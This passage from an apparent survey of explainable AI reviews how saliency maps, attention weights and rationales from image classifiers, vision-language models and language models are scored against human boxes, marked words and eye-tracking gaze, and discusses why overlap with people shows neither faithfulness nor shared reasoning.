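An NSS of 0 is chance. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated location has a higher value on the map than a randomly chosen location elsewhere, so chance is 0.5. If a reader's eyes paused only on "great" and "thanks", the model's weights would give an NSS of 0.32. The AUC would be 0.75, because the fixated word has the higher weight in three of the four pairings of a fixated word with an unfixated one (the exception is "thanks" against "Monday"). The same two words and the same model give an IoU of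 1/3, which sounds much worse than an AUC of 0.75.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and people tend to look there, so a blurry spot in the centre of every image scores fairly well without using any information about the image. One correction, shuffled AUC, takes its comparison points from where people looked in other images, which gives a central spot no advantage.

### Eight patterns, and averages over a dataset

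Boggust and colleagues sorted examples by their scores and by whether the model's answer was right, and found eight recurring patterns. The examples below come from an image classifier. LIME produced the highlights, and a box around the labelled object served as the human marks.

| Overlap | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly the whole box around a trailer truck | Confuser: a "moped" that the model calls a motor scooter |
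| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset: only the tyre of a tractor | Insufficient subset: the faces of two whippets sitting in a "shopping cart" |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck and the field beside it, which the model calls a harvester |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a helmet, for a snowmobile | Distractor: the church behind a "moped", which the model calls a church |

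Some of the wrong answers are due more to the labels than to the model. The photograph with the moped also contains a church, but the dataset allows only one label per image. The patterns can therefore help find bad labels as well as bad models. The patterns' names describe what the model relied on, but they are only as accurate as LIME's highlights.

Boggust and colleagues tried the method in three case studies. In one, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes with a melanoma classifier, comparing LIME highlights with outlines of the lesions. The dermatologist trusted the model more when the highlights matched the lesion, but did not necessarily lose trust when they spilled onto the surrounding skin. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was picking up changes that doctors miss. But many images had highlights on distant skin or on artefacts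 that appeared only in the benign photographs, and the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." That may well have been the right decision, although Boggust and colleagues do not describe a run with the artefacts removed, which would have tested it. Low overlap made the dermatologist curious in some cases and distrustful in others, depending on medical knowledge that the overlap score does not include.

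In another case study, a researcher who had helped invent a saliency method spent 45 minutes examining beer reviews. The researcher noticed that the word "beautiful" was enough for the model to predict a high score for appearance, and found reviews with incomplete or incorrect human marks that an earlier manual inspection had missed. The last case study reversed the procedure. A user brushed over part of a photograph, and the software listed the classes whose saliency maps best matched the brushed area. Brushing a dog returned dog breeds, and brushing a hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Brushing a hand, for which the model had no class, returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". These demonstrations had very few users and no comparison group, so they show what the patterns can reveal but not how often they mislead.

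*Explanation Alignment* averages overlap over a whole dataset and reports it next to accuracy. In its clearest test, two networks learned to classify handwritten digits that had a coloured square in the corner. The colour always indicated the digit for the first network and was random for the second. On test images where the colour indicated the digit, their accuracy was 99.6% and 98.1%, so accuracy alone would not have raised suspicion. But the most salient pixel lay on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first network, against 69.9% for the second. Randomising the colours cut the first network's accuracy to 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied on the colour.

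Average overlap worked here because the square and the digit are in different places. Overlap would stay high if the misleading cue were on the object itself, such as a texture or a tint. The scores also need a reference point, because the sound network's average IoU was 0.294, which would look like failure to anyone expecting a good model to approach 1.

### What the human marks record

Papers often call the human side of these comparisons "human reasoning" or "human attention", but the marks come from quite different activities.

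A box or an outline records where an object is, and a person can draw one without considering how they recognised the object. Boggust and colleagues point out that a person may need only the face to recognise a dog, but may recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck only because of the ice rink around it. Some masks involve even less human judgement. For the digits, *Explanation Alignment* treated all the bright pixels as the human explanation, and for a network that detects smiles, it used a region around the mouth.

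Marked words come closer to reasons than where people look, because annotators know they are being asked to explain something. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had ten crowd workers mark each film review with the instruction to "select words and phrases which explain the positive (or negative) sentiment". The workers already had the label, so their marks justify someone else's verdict. For photographs, the workers drew a loop around the areas that explained the object. Mohseni and colleagues then trimmed every loop to the object's exact outline to remove drawing errors. This would also have removed any background that a worker had circled on purpose, such as an ice rink.

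Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave participants a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. Participants used a mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting another person answer the question. A separate group got 78.7% of answers right using the partly sharpened pictures, against 80.0% with the original photographs. The sharpened regions were nearly sufficient for people to answer, which no one has shown for most boxes. However, the regions reflect what one person thinks another needs to see. When participants weren't given the answer, they tended to explore and sometimes stopped too soon. For example, someone counting players might sharpen two, answer "two" and never uncover the third.

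Gaze is the least deliberate record. It includes false starts and habits, and it omits whatever people take in without moving their eyes. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *HumanVQA* that people can take in a good deal this way. They flashed photographs for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for an eye movement, and only afterwards asked a question with two possible answers. People answered correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gaze map of each trial would show only the single point where the eyes were resting.

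In the same experiment, the human baseline depended heavily on the procedure. When participants read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Agreement between one person and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat people who could search. These results concern answers rather than highlights, but viewing time and task also affect where people look, so a gaze map is hard to interpret without its protocol.

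People also disagree with each other about where to look, so a score of 1 is usually unattainable. Careful studies report the agreement between people as a ceiling. That agreement was a rank correlation of 0.623 for the sharpened regions that Das and colleagues collected, and it was below 0.3 in a recent study that compared individual viewers' gaze.

### Question answering and image classification, 2016 to 2025

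Das and colleagues compared their sharpened regions with the attention weights of two networks that answer questions about photographs. They reduced each map to a 14-by-14 grid and calculated rank correlations.

| Map | All images | Images where people avoided the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Best question-answering model | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
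| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The saliency model had learned from the gaze of people who looked at photographs with no task, so its maps could not depend on the question. They still matched the human maps almost twice as well as those of the best question-answering network did. Centre bias explains part of this. The saliency model's maps had a correlation of 0.877 with a plain central spot, compared with 0.458 for the human maps. When Das and colleagues kept only the images whose human maps had no positive correlation with the spot, the saliency model's correlation with the human maps fell below zero, and the question-answering network matched them better.

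That subset is a harsh test because any map with weight in the middle scores lower on it. But 0.114 is still a weak match, and the drop from 0.264 suggests that part of the network's overlap with people came from weight in the centre. The more accurate of the two networks matched people slightly better, and Das and colleagues thought that overlap might grow as models improved.

For image classifiers, it did not. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared plain gradient maps from 84 networks with human maps from an online game called ClickMe. Players reveal parts of a photograph to a neural network, which has to name the object as quickly as possible. They favoured animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. Fel and colleagues divided each rank correlation between a network's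 maps and the players' maps by 0.66, the agreement between random halves of the players.

The network DenseNet121 had the best match, at 38% of the human level, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, overlap tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of images correctly but reached only 22% of the human level, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat the average of all the human maps, which is roughly a central blob and is the same for every image.

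*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks, about 30% of them as accurate as people. Overlap was highest for a network trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, and dropped steeply as accuracy rose further. Linsley and colleagues think that accurate networks use features that people ignore, such as background textures and watermarks.

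This is plausible, but both papers rely on gradient maps, and gradients are noisier in some kinds of network than in others, so a falling score could partly reflect maps that have become harder to read. Testing this requires more than one saliency method. Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) made such a comparison on a small scale in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*. They applied two methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI (which scores whole regions of an image), to four classifiers, using 100 photographs with human masks that Mohseni and colleagues had collected. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet and EfficientNet, and two networks built on attention, Swin-T and CaiT. The average IoU scores were as follows.

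| Classifier | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin-T | 0.079 | 0.264 |

Swin-T ranks last for agreement with people under XRAI but first under Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues summarise this as a reversal, in which convolutional networks align better with people under XRAI and attention-based ones under Grad-CAM. That summary is broader than their results support, because CaiT scores poorly with both methods and the two convolutional networks still have the higher average under Grad-CAM (0.203 against 0.183). The difference between Swin-T and ResNet under Grad-CAM was also not statistically significant. Still, anyone picking the "most human-like" classifier would have picked a different one with each method, though the classifiers and photographs were the same. Boggust and colleagues had already warned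 against comparing scores across methods, since smooth blobs tend to score higher than scattered pixels. Swin-T's change in rank shows that comparisons between networks can also be unreliable, even when the same method is used for all of them.

The decline that Fel and Linsley found is therefore well supported for gradient maps. It is unknown whether Grad-CAM or a deletion method would show the same decline across hundreds of networks.

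### Vision-language models: maps from inside, and maps on request

Vision-language models accept an image together with text, so researchers can ask one to list the coordinates of important places in an image, then draw a map from its reply. They can also still compute a map from numbers inside the model, as in all the studies above. Papers describe both kinds of map as the model's "attention", but a map drawn from the model's reply is a kind of answer, so it can be as unfaithful as a free-text rationale.

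Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, computed maps from the attention weights of four small captioning models, which they trained on the same data. Each model paired an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of features, with a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer (ViT), and the decoder was either an LSTM (an older recurrent design) or a Transformer. An eye tracker recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. Of these people, 22 described the scene, and the other 27 did a social task in which they said what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

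The table gives each map's rank correlation with human gaze as a percentage of the agreement between two people, before and after a statistical correction for centre bias. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are much larger models that other organisations trained.

| Map | Describe | Describe, corrected | Social | Social, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT + LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
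| Convolutional + Transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT + Transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Average gaze on the other images | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of the people in the photo | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

A match of 89% is less impressive than it sounds, given the simple baselines in the bottom two rows. When people described a scene, the average of where they had looked in other photographs predicted their gaze better than any of the four trained models. In the social task, outlining every person in the picture also did better than the models. The ceiling is also low, because two people's gaze on the same photograph correlated at only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task.

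The LSTM maps spread attention almost evenly over 195 of the 196 grid cells, whereas human gaze concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation doesn't capture this difference because it uses only the order of the cells, not how much their values differ. A heatmap with so little contrast would show a viewer hardly anything unless the software stretched the colours. The Transformer maps were more concentrated and changed more between tasks, but they were worse at matching where people looked.

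Each Transformer also has 32 sets of attention weights, and Christian and colleagues reported the one that best matched human gaze. They chose it on some images and scored it on others, so a chance match on the first images would not inflate the score. But the result describes only the most human-like set, and a different set might matter more to the caption. All four models still predicted gaze beyond what centre bias explains, and Molmo kept most of its score after the correction.

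Other work with internal maps also finds partial overlap. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that 42% of the ten image patches with the most model attention fell within the area of human gaze, and 68% after training on gaze. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses models that match pictures with captions to predict where listeners will look, scoring the parts of a picture for each word of a sentence. These word-by-word predictions are coarser than the moment-by-moment timing of an eye-tracking experiment.

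Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used maps that models produced when asked as well as maps taken from their internals. For each of 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes, Zhang asked Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to search for an object, such as a bottle, and separately to study the scene for a memory test. Zhang built each requested map from the coordinates in 20 replies. Existing datasets supplied gaze data for every scene from ten people who had searched it and ten others who had studied it. The table shows average Pearson correlations, which compare the values of two maps rather than their ranks.

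| Instruction to the model | Qwen, searchers' gaze | Qwen, studiers' gaze | Gemma, searchers' gaze | Gemma, studiers' gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Study, object present | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Study, object absent | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Both models matched people better when they were given the same goal as the people. The high scores for visible objects are the least informative, because the prompt told the model to point at the object if it was visible, and people look at what they are searching for. Scenes without the object are a better test, since the model has to infer where a bottle, for example, would probably be. In those scenes, its correlations of 0.40 and 0.45 were higher than the 0.30 of a well-known gaze predictor trained on people viewing images freely,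 but lower than the 0.54 of a system trained on this dataset. The scores also changed with the instruction, which centre bias alone cannot explain.

Zhang then computed maps from the same models' attention weights. These also matched people better when the goals agreed, but they matched less well overall than the locations the models named, even though Zhang had used 54 pilot images to select the layers that best fitted human gaze. Qwen's written reasoning suggests a reason for this difference. In scenes without the object, Qwen often concluded first that the object was missing and then listed places where one might expect it. These coordinates were a reasonable reply to the prompt, but Qwen gave them after it had finished searching. The order of the points also did not match the order of human fixations during search.

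In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded the gaze of ten students as they looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other places for ten seconds each. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o, produced maps of the same pictures.

| Model | Pearson correlation | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 | 1.131 | 0.840 |
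| GPT-4o | 0.515 | 0.988 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.514 | 1.006 | 0.821 |
| Claude | 0.425 | 0.827 | 0.779 |

Wang and Vallejo call the results "risk heatmaps" and conclude that GPT-4o can find the risky regions that draw human attention. But in their prompt, which they print in full, they told the model to act as an expert "predicting a population-averaged fixation density map", to give high weight to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and text, and to apply a mild centre bias. The maps therefore show how well a model can predict human gaze with a lot of help from the prompt. They don't show which parts of a picture GPT-4o uses when it judges a scene to be dangerous, because Wang and Vallejo didn't ask it to make that judgment.

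The students expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least, not to look for hazards. The paper also doesn't report how well a central spot would score or how closely the students' gaze agreed, so we can't tell how much of the AUC of 0.806 a central spot would achieve alone. The method looks promising as a cheap way to predict gaze, but it provides almost no evidence that the model attends to a scene the way people do.

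### Marked words and language models

Studies of text also find a difference between highlights computed from a model and reasons produced on request. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examines software that reads hospital notes and assigns standard diagnosis codes. The coding models' own rationales overlapped very little with the words that human annotators had marked. A simple method that links medical terms in the notes to the codes matched the annotators better, and a general language model prompted to give rationales matched them best. But the language model had not assigned the codes, so a hospital that chose explanations by overlap would get rationales that did not come from the software making the decisions.

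In law, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports experts' objections to rationales for predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Because experts' time is expensive, the study also tried language models as substitute judges. In several set-ups, their agreement with one of the experts was "fair", between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance, but with only 30 documents, the margins of error were too wide to rely on this result. The expert's verdicts were stable from one rationale to another, while the language models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

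Language models have also begun to write the reference rationales used in place of human ones. For *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model wrote the rationales, and two people then checked a subset. The two agreed moderately (0.64, where 1 is perfect) about which words make a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical, and more closely about sentiment, where words like "excellent" stand out. Checking an existing rationale is easier than marking a blank text, and it may lead people to accept words they would not have chosen. A high score against such a reference could partly measure how well one model agrees with another.

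## Whether a match shows shared reasoning

Agreement between a model's highlights and people's marks has several possible causes, and shared reasoning is only one of them. To conclude from a match that a model reasoned as a person would, one needs four premises:

1. The highlights show what the model used.
2. The human marks show what people use for the same task.
3. The highlights and the marks fall on the same places.
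4. Using the same places means using the same properties of them and combining those properties in the same way.

An overlap score measures only whether the model's highlights fall in the same places as a person's. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, point out that earlier work generally assumed the highlights were faithful to the model's reasoning. Without that assumption, a match is no evidence that the model reasons like a person.

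### Unfaithful rationales that match people

For the four-word review, the rationale "great, thanks" has an IoU of 1, even though it leaves out "Monday". IoU doesn't detect the omission because it compares only the rationale and the human marks. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this objection to overlap metrics in general, because they compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model.

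Overlap and faithfulness could still occur together in practice if models mostly learn to use the evidence that people use. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They used five language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo) and three datasets with human-marked words. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and in MedicalBios, it assigns a short biography to one of five medical occupations.

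Some rationales were word lists that the models produced on request. For the three open models, Fayyaz and colleagues also computed rationales from attention weights and gradients. They measured overlap with an F1 score, which combines the two coverage scores. To measure faithfulness, they masked the rationale's words and counted how often the answer changed. The table shows both measures as percentages for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on each task, with rationales as long as the human ones.

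| Words masked | e-SNLI overlap | e-SNLI answers changed | FEVER overlap | FEVER answers changed | MedicalBios overlap | MedicalBios answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named on request | 30.0 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 11.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Highest attention weights | 28.6 | 29.7 | 34.8 | 11.3 | 29.6 | 10.7 |
| Largest gradients | 44.6 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 41.7 | 15.2 |
| Largest gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0 | 36.3 | 14.0 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
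| Random | 26.5 | 28.3 | 33.9 | 8.7 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Marked by people | 100 | 51.0 | 100 | 18.0 | 100 | 22.3 |

On e-SNLI and FEVER, the same method came first on both measures. On MedicalBios, the words the model named when asked matched people's choices best, but masking them changed the answer for 18 of about 112 biographies, compared with 21 for the words chosen by gradient × input. This reversal is weak evidence because it rests on a difference of three biographies.

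The discrepancy was much larger in Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, its gradient rationales had an overlap of 46.5, well above the 26.5 for random words, but masking them changed none of its answers. Masking the entire input also changed none, because the model so strongly favoured certain labels. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that masking the rationales changed from 0 to 50%, while overlap rose only to 49.7. The overlap score therefore barely reflected whether the model's answers depended on the words. The comparison is flawed, though, because Fayyaz and colleagues measured overlap on rationales for the correct label and faithfulness on rationales for the model's own answer, and the untuned Mistral was wrong on 69% of the pairs.

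The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for overlap. People marked words without knowing anything about the model, and masking those words still changed more answers than masking any computed rationale did. In eight of the nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset, the human marks did at least as well as every other method. The models evidently depended on much of the same information as people. But one e-SNLI pair describes five children chasing a ball and then states that there are ten children. Masking "five" and "ten" removes the contradiction, so any competent system would have to change its answer, however it had reached the original one.

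### Faithful maps that differ from people

Shen (2025) used a method called GLIMPSE to make saliency maps for Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, and compared them with the regions that participants had sharpened in the experiment by Das and colleagues. GLIMPSE multiplies attention weights by their gradients, carries the result through the layers, giving later layers more weight, and combines the maps for all the words of the reply.

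Two maps had negative overlap scores even though the model answered both questions correctly. One question asked what type of court a photograph showed. People concentrated on the player, while the map highlighted the court's surface and lines, and the model answered that it was a clay tennis court. The surface is better evidence of a clay court than the player is. People may also have understood the question differently, since a player with a racket is good evidence for someone who takes "type of court" to mean the sport. The other question asked whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. People concentrated on the boat, while the map highlighted the oars and the splash, and the model answered "backward".

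The model probably did use the surface. Over the whole dataset, removing the patches that GLIMPSE ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing the patches chosen by five rival methods. A direct test for this photograph would be to cover the player, then the surface, and ask the question again each time.

Mismatches like these also cast doubt on the assumption that one set of human marks shows what people use to make a decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people often have several valid explanations for the same decision, especially in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. If only one of these explanations is used as the reference, the others are scored as errors.

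### The same places, used differently

Even a faithful map that falls exactly where a person would look gives only a location. A highlight on the tennis court does not indicate whether the model used its colour, its texture or its lines. Nor does it indicate how the model combined what it found. Suppose three models score reviews from 0 to 2 and respond only to "great" and "thanks":

| Rule | Both words | Only "great" | Only "thanks" | Neither | SHAP score of each word when both are present |
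|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for each word | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give 2 only if both are present | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give 2 if at least one is present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under the "both" rule, the first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 2. Under the "at least one" rule, the first contributes 2 and the second 0. Every SHAP average is therefore 1, so all three models produce the same highlights and match a person's marks perfectly. Deleting "thanks" would tell the models apart, because the score would become 0 under the "both" rule, 2 under the "at least one" rule and 1 in the remaining model.

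One of Shen's examples of a wrong answer has the same ambiguity. Asked which sex used a restroom, the model answered both, but the correct answer was male. The map highlighted the sinks, and Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. But the model's reply mentions both urinals and sinks, so the mistake may be in what it inferred from them, which a heatmap cannot show.

Highlighted words can also play different roles in a decision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science to argue that people explain behaviour by its causes and by the intentions they attribute to the actor. People do the same with models. A reader may take a highlight as a summary that the model made first and then used to decide, or as evidence that the model picked out after deciding.

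Models that select words and then predict from them guarantee neither reading, because the selector may already have made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who calls a film about Iran's history interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. A selector trained to copy human rationales might classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", since people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The highlight would match the words people mark, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the classification.

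A highlight can carry information in the positions of its words as well as in the words themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On one set of film reviews, it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained usable information that no reader would look for. This doesn't prove that the model's predictor used this information, since verdicts may appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

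Jacovi and Goldberg reject requiring plausible highlights as a remedy, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, while whoever gives it may want to persuade them. They propose that the model first decide from the full text. A selector then chooses supporting words, and the model confirms its decision using only those words. The highlight can then be honestly labelled as evidence, but "great, thanks" would still pass this check for the four-word review.

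### The case against plausibility as a criterion

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should stop choosing or training explanation methods for plausibility. The practice is common. In a review they cite of 181 papers that tested new methods quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

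Their main objection is that if developers keep a model fixed and pick the saliency method that matches people best, the model's answers stay the same, but its wrong answers get more convincing maps along with its right ones. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer a misleading explanation. They compared 16 heatmap methods on classifiers that graded brain tumours from MRI scans, and the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This result is almost inevitable unless a method is more plausible only when the model is right, but it is still evidence against treating a gain in plausibility as harmless.

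How well a saliency map matches human maps can depend heavily on the method that produced it. Without the extra weight GLIMPSE gives to later layers, its rank correlation with the human maps falls from 0.250 to −0.167 for the same model and photographs. Shen reports the settings that scored best.

Jin and colleagues also prove a result about people who work with an AI system. Let $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{H}}$ be the accuracy of the system and of the person, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the chance that the person accepts the system's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If people who reject an answer fall back on their own judgement, and their accuracy does not depend on whether the system is right, then

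$$p_{\text{team}} = p_{\text{AI}}\,a_1 + p_{\text{H}}\bigl[p_{\text{AI}}(1-a_1) + (1-p_{\text{AI}})(1-a_0)\bigr]$$

When explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, $a_1$ equals $a_0$, and the formula reduces to a weighted average of the system's and the person's accuracies, so the team cannot beat the better of the two. For example, suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. If the person accepts 90% of the system's answers, whether right or wrong, the team reaches 79%. If the person still accepts 90% of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, the team reaches 84.6%. So plausibility helps a team only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In earlier work on the 16 methods, Jin and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions.

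The argument also depends on plausible maps making people more likely to accept an answer. To test this, Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours with an AI system's help. The surgeons rated the heatmaps 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the system and 3.82 when it did not. It is unclear whether the maps led the surgeons to agree. The surgeons had made their own judgement first and were asked to rate how closely the map matched it, so those who already agreed with the system may have rated its maps more generously. Jin and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty, but this does not rule out that explanation.

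### Where overlap is useful

Jin and colleagues still suggest using overlap as a signal for a specific purpose, such as finding errors or biases, and testing how well it serves that purpose.

Overlap can help prioritize cases for inspection. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, sorted a classifier's results by whether the answer was correct and whether people found the map reasonable. The classifier labelled photographs as showing a man or a woman. It was right on 616 of 750 test images, but for 310 of those 616 the map missed necessary details or included irrelevant ones, such as a bicycle. Accuracy alone would have given no reason to examine those 310. Some of them may be like the tennis court, where the unexpected evidence was good, so an unreasonable map is a reason to test the model but does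 not by itself show that the model is flawed.

*ExSum* (2022) defends overlap because explanations close to what people expect are easier to understand, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Jin and colleagues agree that familiar features are enough for understanding but deny that they are necessary. In their example, a model identifies a bee by the flower. The heatmap alone is puzzling, but a caption naming the highlighted features makes the model's mistake clear.

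### Training models to match people

If developers train a model to match human marks, the model may come to rely on different evidence, or only its maps may change. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for mismatch to the usual training loss. Leaving out the separate weights they gave to different kinds of image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(M, M')$$

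where $M$ is the model's Grad-CAM map, $M'$ is a mask that a person drew and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned the classifier with 295 such masks and compared it with one fine-tuned on labels alone.

| Measure | Labels only | Labels and masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Maps judged reasonable | 45.2% | 81.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.13% | 82.93% |
| Wrong answers with a reasonable map | 33 | 94 |

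Out of 750 images, 273 more had reasonable maps, but only six more had correct answers, which was not a statistically significant increase. Among the wrong answers, the share with a reasonable map rose from 25% to 73%, so a user who relied on the maps to catch errors would have been worse off. When labels were scarce, the masks did improve a standard measure of classification, by 7.7% with one training image per class and by 1.9% with 50. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so bicycles and kitchens were as informative as before, and accuracy on these photographs can't show whether the network had stopped using those cues.

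*Saliency-R1*, by Gong and colleagues, builds the match into reinforcement learning. The vision-language model writes several replies to each question, and training favours those with a higher reward:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + \frac{\text{saliency inside the human box}}{\text{saliency over the whole image}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and the share of images whose most salient point fell inside it rose from 24.5% to 38.6%. Much of this came from the rest of the training, since a version without the saliency reward reached 25.3% and 32.6% on these two measures. The saliency reward also raised average performance across nine benchmarks by 1.5%. A version trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full version, which suggests that learning to match the boxes also helped the model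 answer questions.

Gong and colleagues also claim that the maps became more faithful, but this is less clear. They measure faithful reasoning by overlap with the boxes, so the map of the tennis court would count as unfaithful. Their deletion tests compared saliency methods on a smaller base model, before this training. Their maps also show only the direct contribution of each image patch to a word, because tracing indirect contributions through other parts of the network takes a lot of computation. They cite evidence that indirect contributions are minor in ordinary models. But training that rewards the direct contributions could make the indirect ones matter more, by moving the direct ones into the box while other information still reached the answer indirectly.

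Other studies report mixed effects. *REFER* (2023) finds that training on human highlights of text improved plausibility and faithfulness, but that task performance fell as the share of human supervision grew. Ying and colleagues note that some earlier gains in visual question answering persisted when random regions replaced the human annotations, so agreement with people could not have caused them. Their own method passed this control and improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions whose usual answers differed from those in training. Its predictions were more accurate when its explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. But the method combined penalties on the maps with altered training images, so the gain can't be attributed to the maps alone.

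Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured overlap and accuracy separately. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that hinted at the correct label: a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random. Penalties on the maps raised overlap by up to 14 percentage points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same test images to choose the strength of each training method. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful in perturbation tests.

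Dembinsky and colleagues tested what a network relied on without using a saliency map. They gave it images that contained only the clothing and images that contained only the shortcut, then subtracted its accuracy on the shortcut images from its accuracy on the clothing images. Training on clothing-only images shifted this difference towards the clothing when the shortcut could be separated from it. When the shortcut was a tint, which could not be separated because it also covered the clothing, the gains in accuracy were weaker and less consistent.

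## What readers infer from highlights

Overlap scores and deletion tests don't measure how people interpret a saliency map. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes the steps a reader takes to get from patches of colour to a belief about the model, using a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. The reader notices the most prominent red patch, recalls what red means on a heatmap, then interprets the patch using whatever they know about the model, its training data and the method that produced the map. Most readers know little about those three things and may rely on their own judgement of the photograph instead.

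### A theory of how people read a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. They propose that people who have no explanation expect a model to decide as they would themselves. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and their belief shifts towards the answer whose map fits best. For an image $x$, a saliency map $e$ and a possible answer $c$, Bayes' rule gives

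$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

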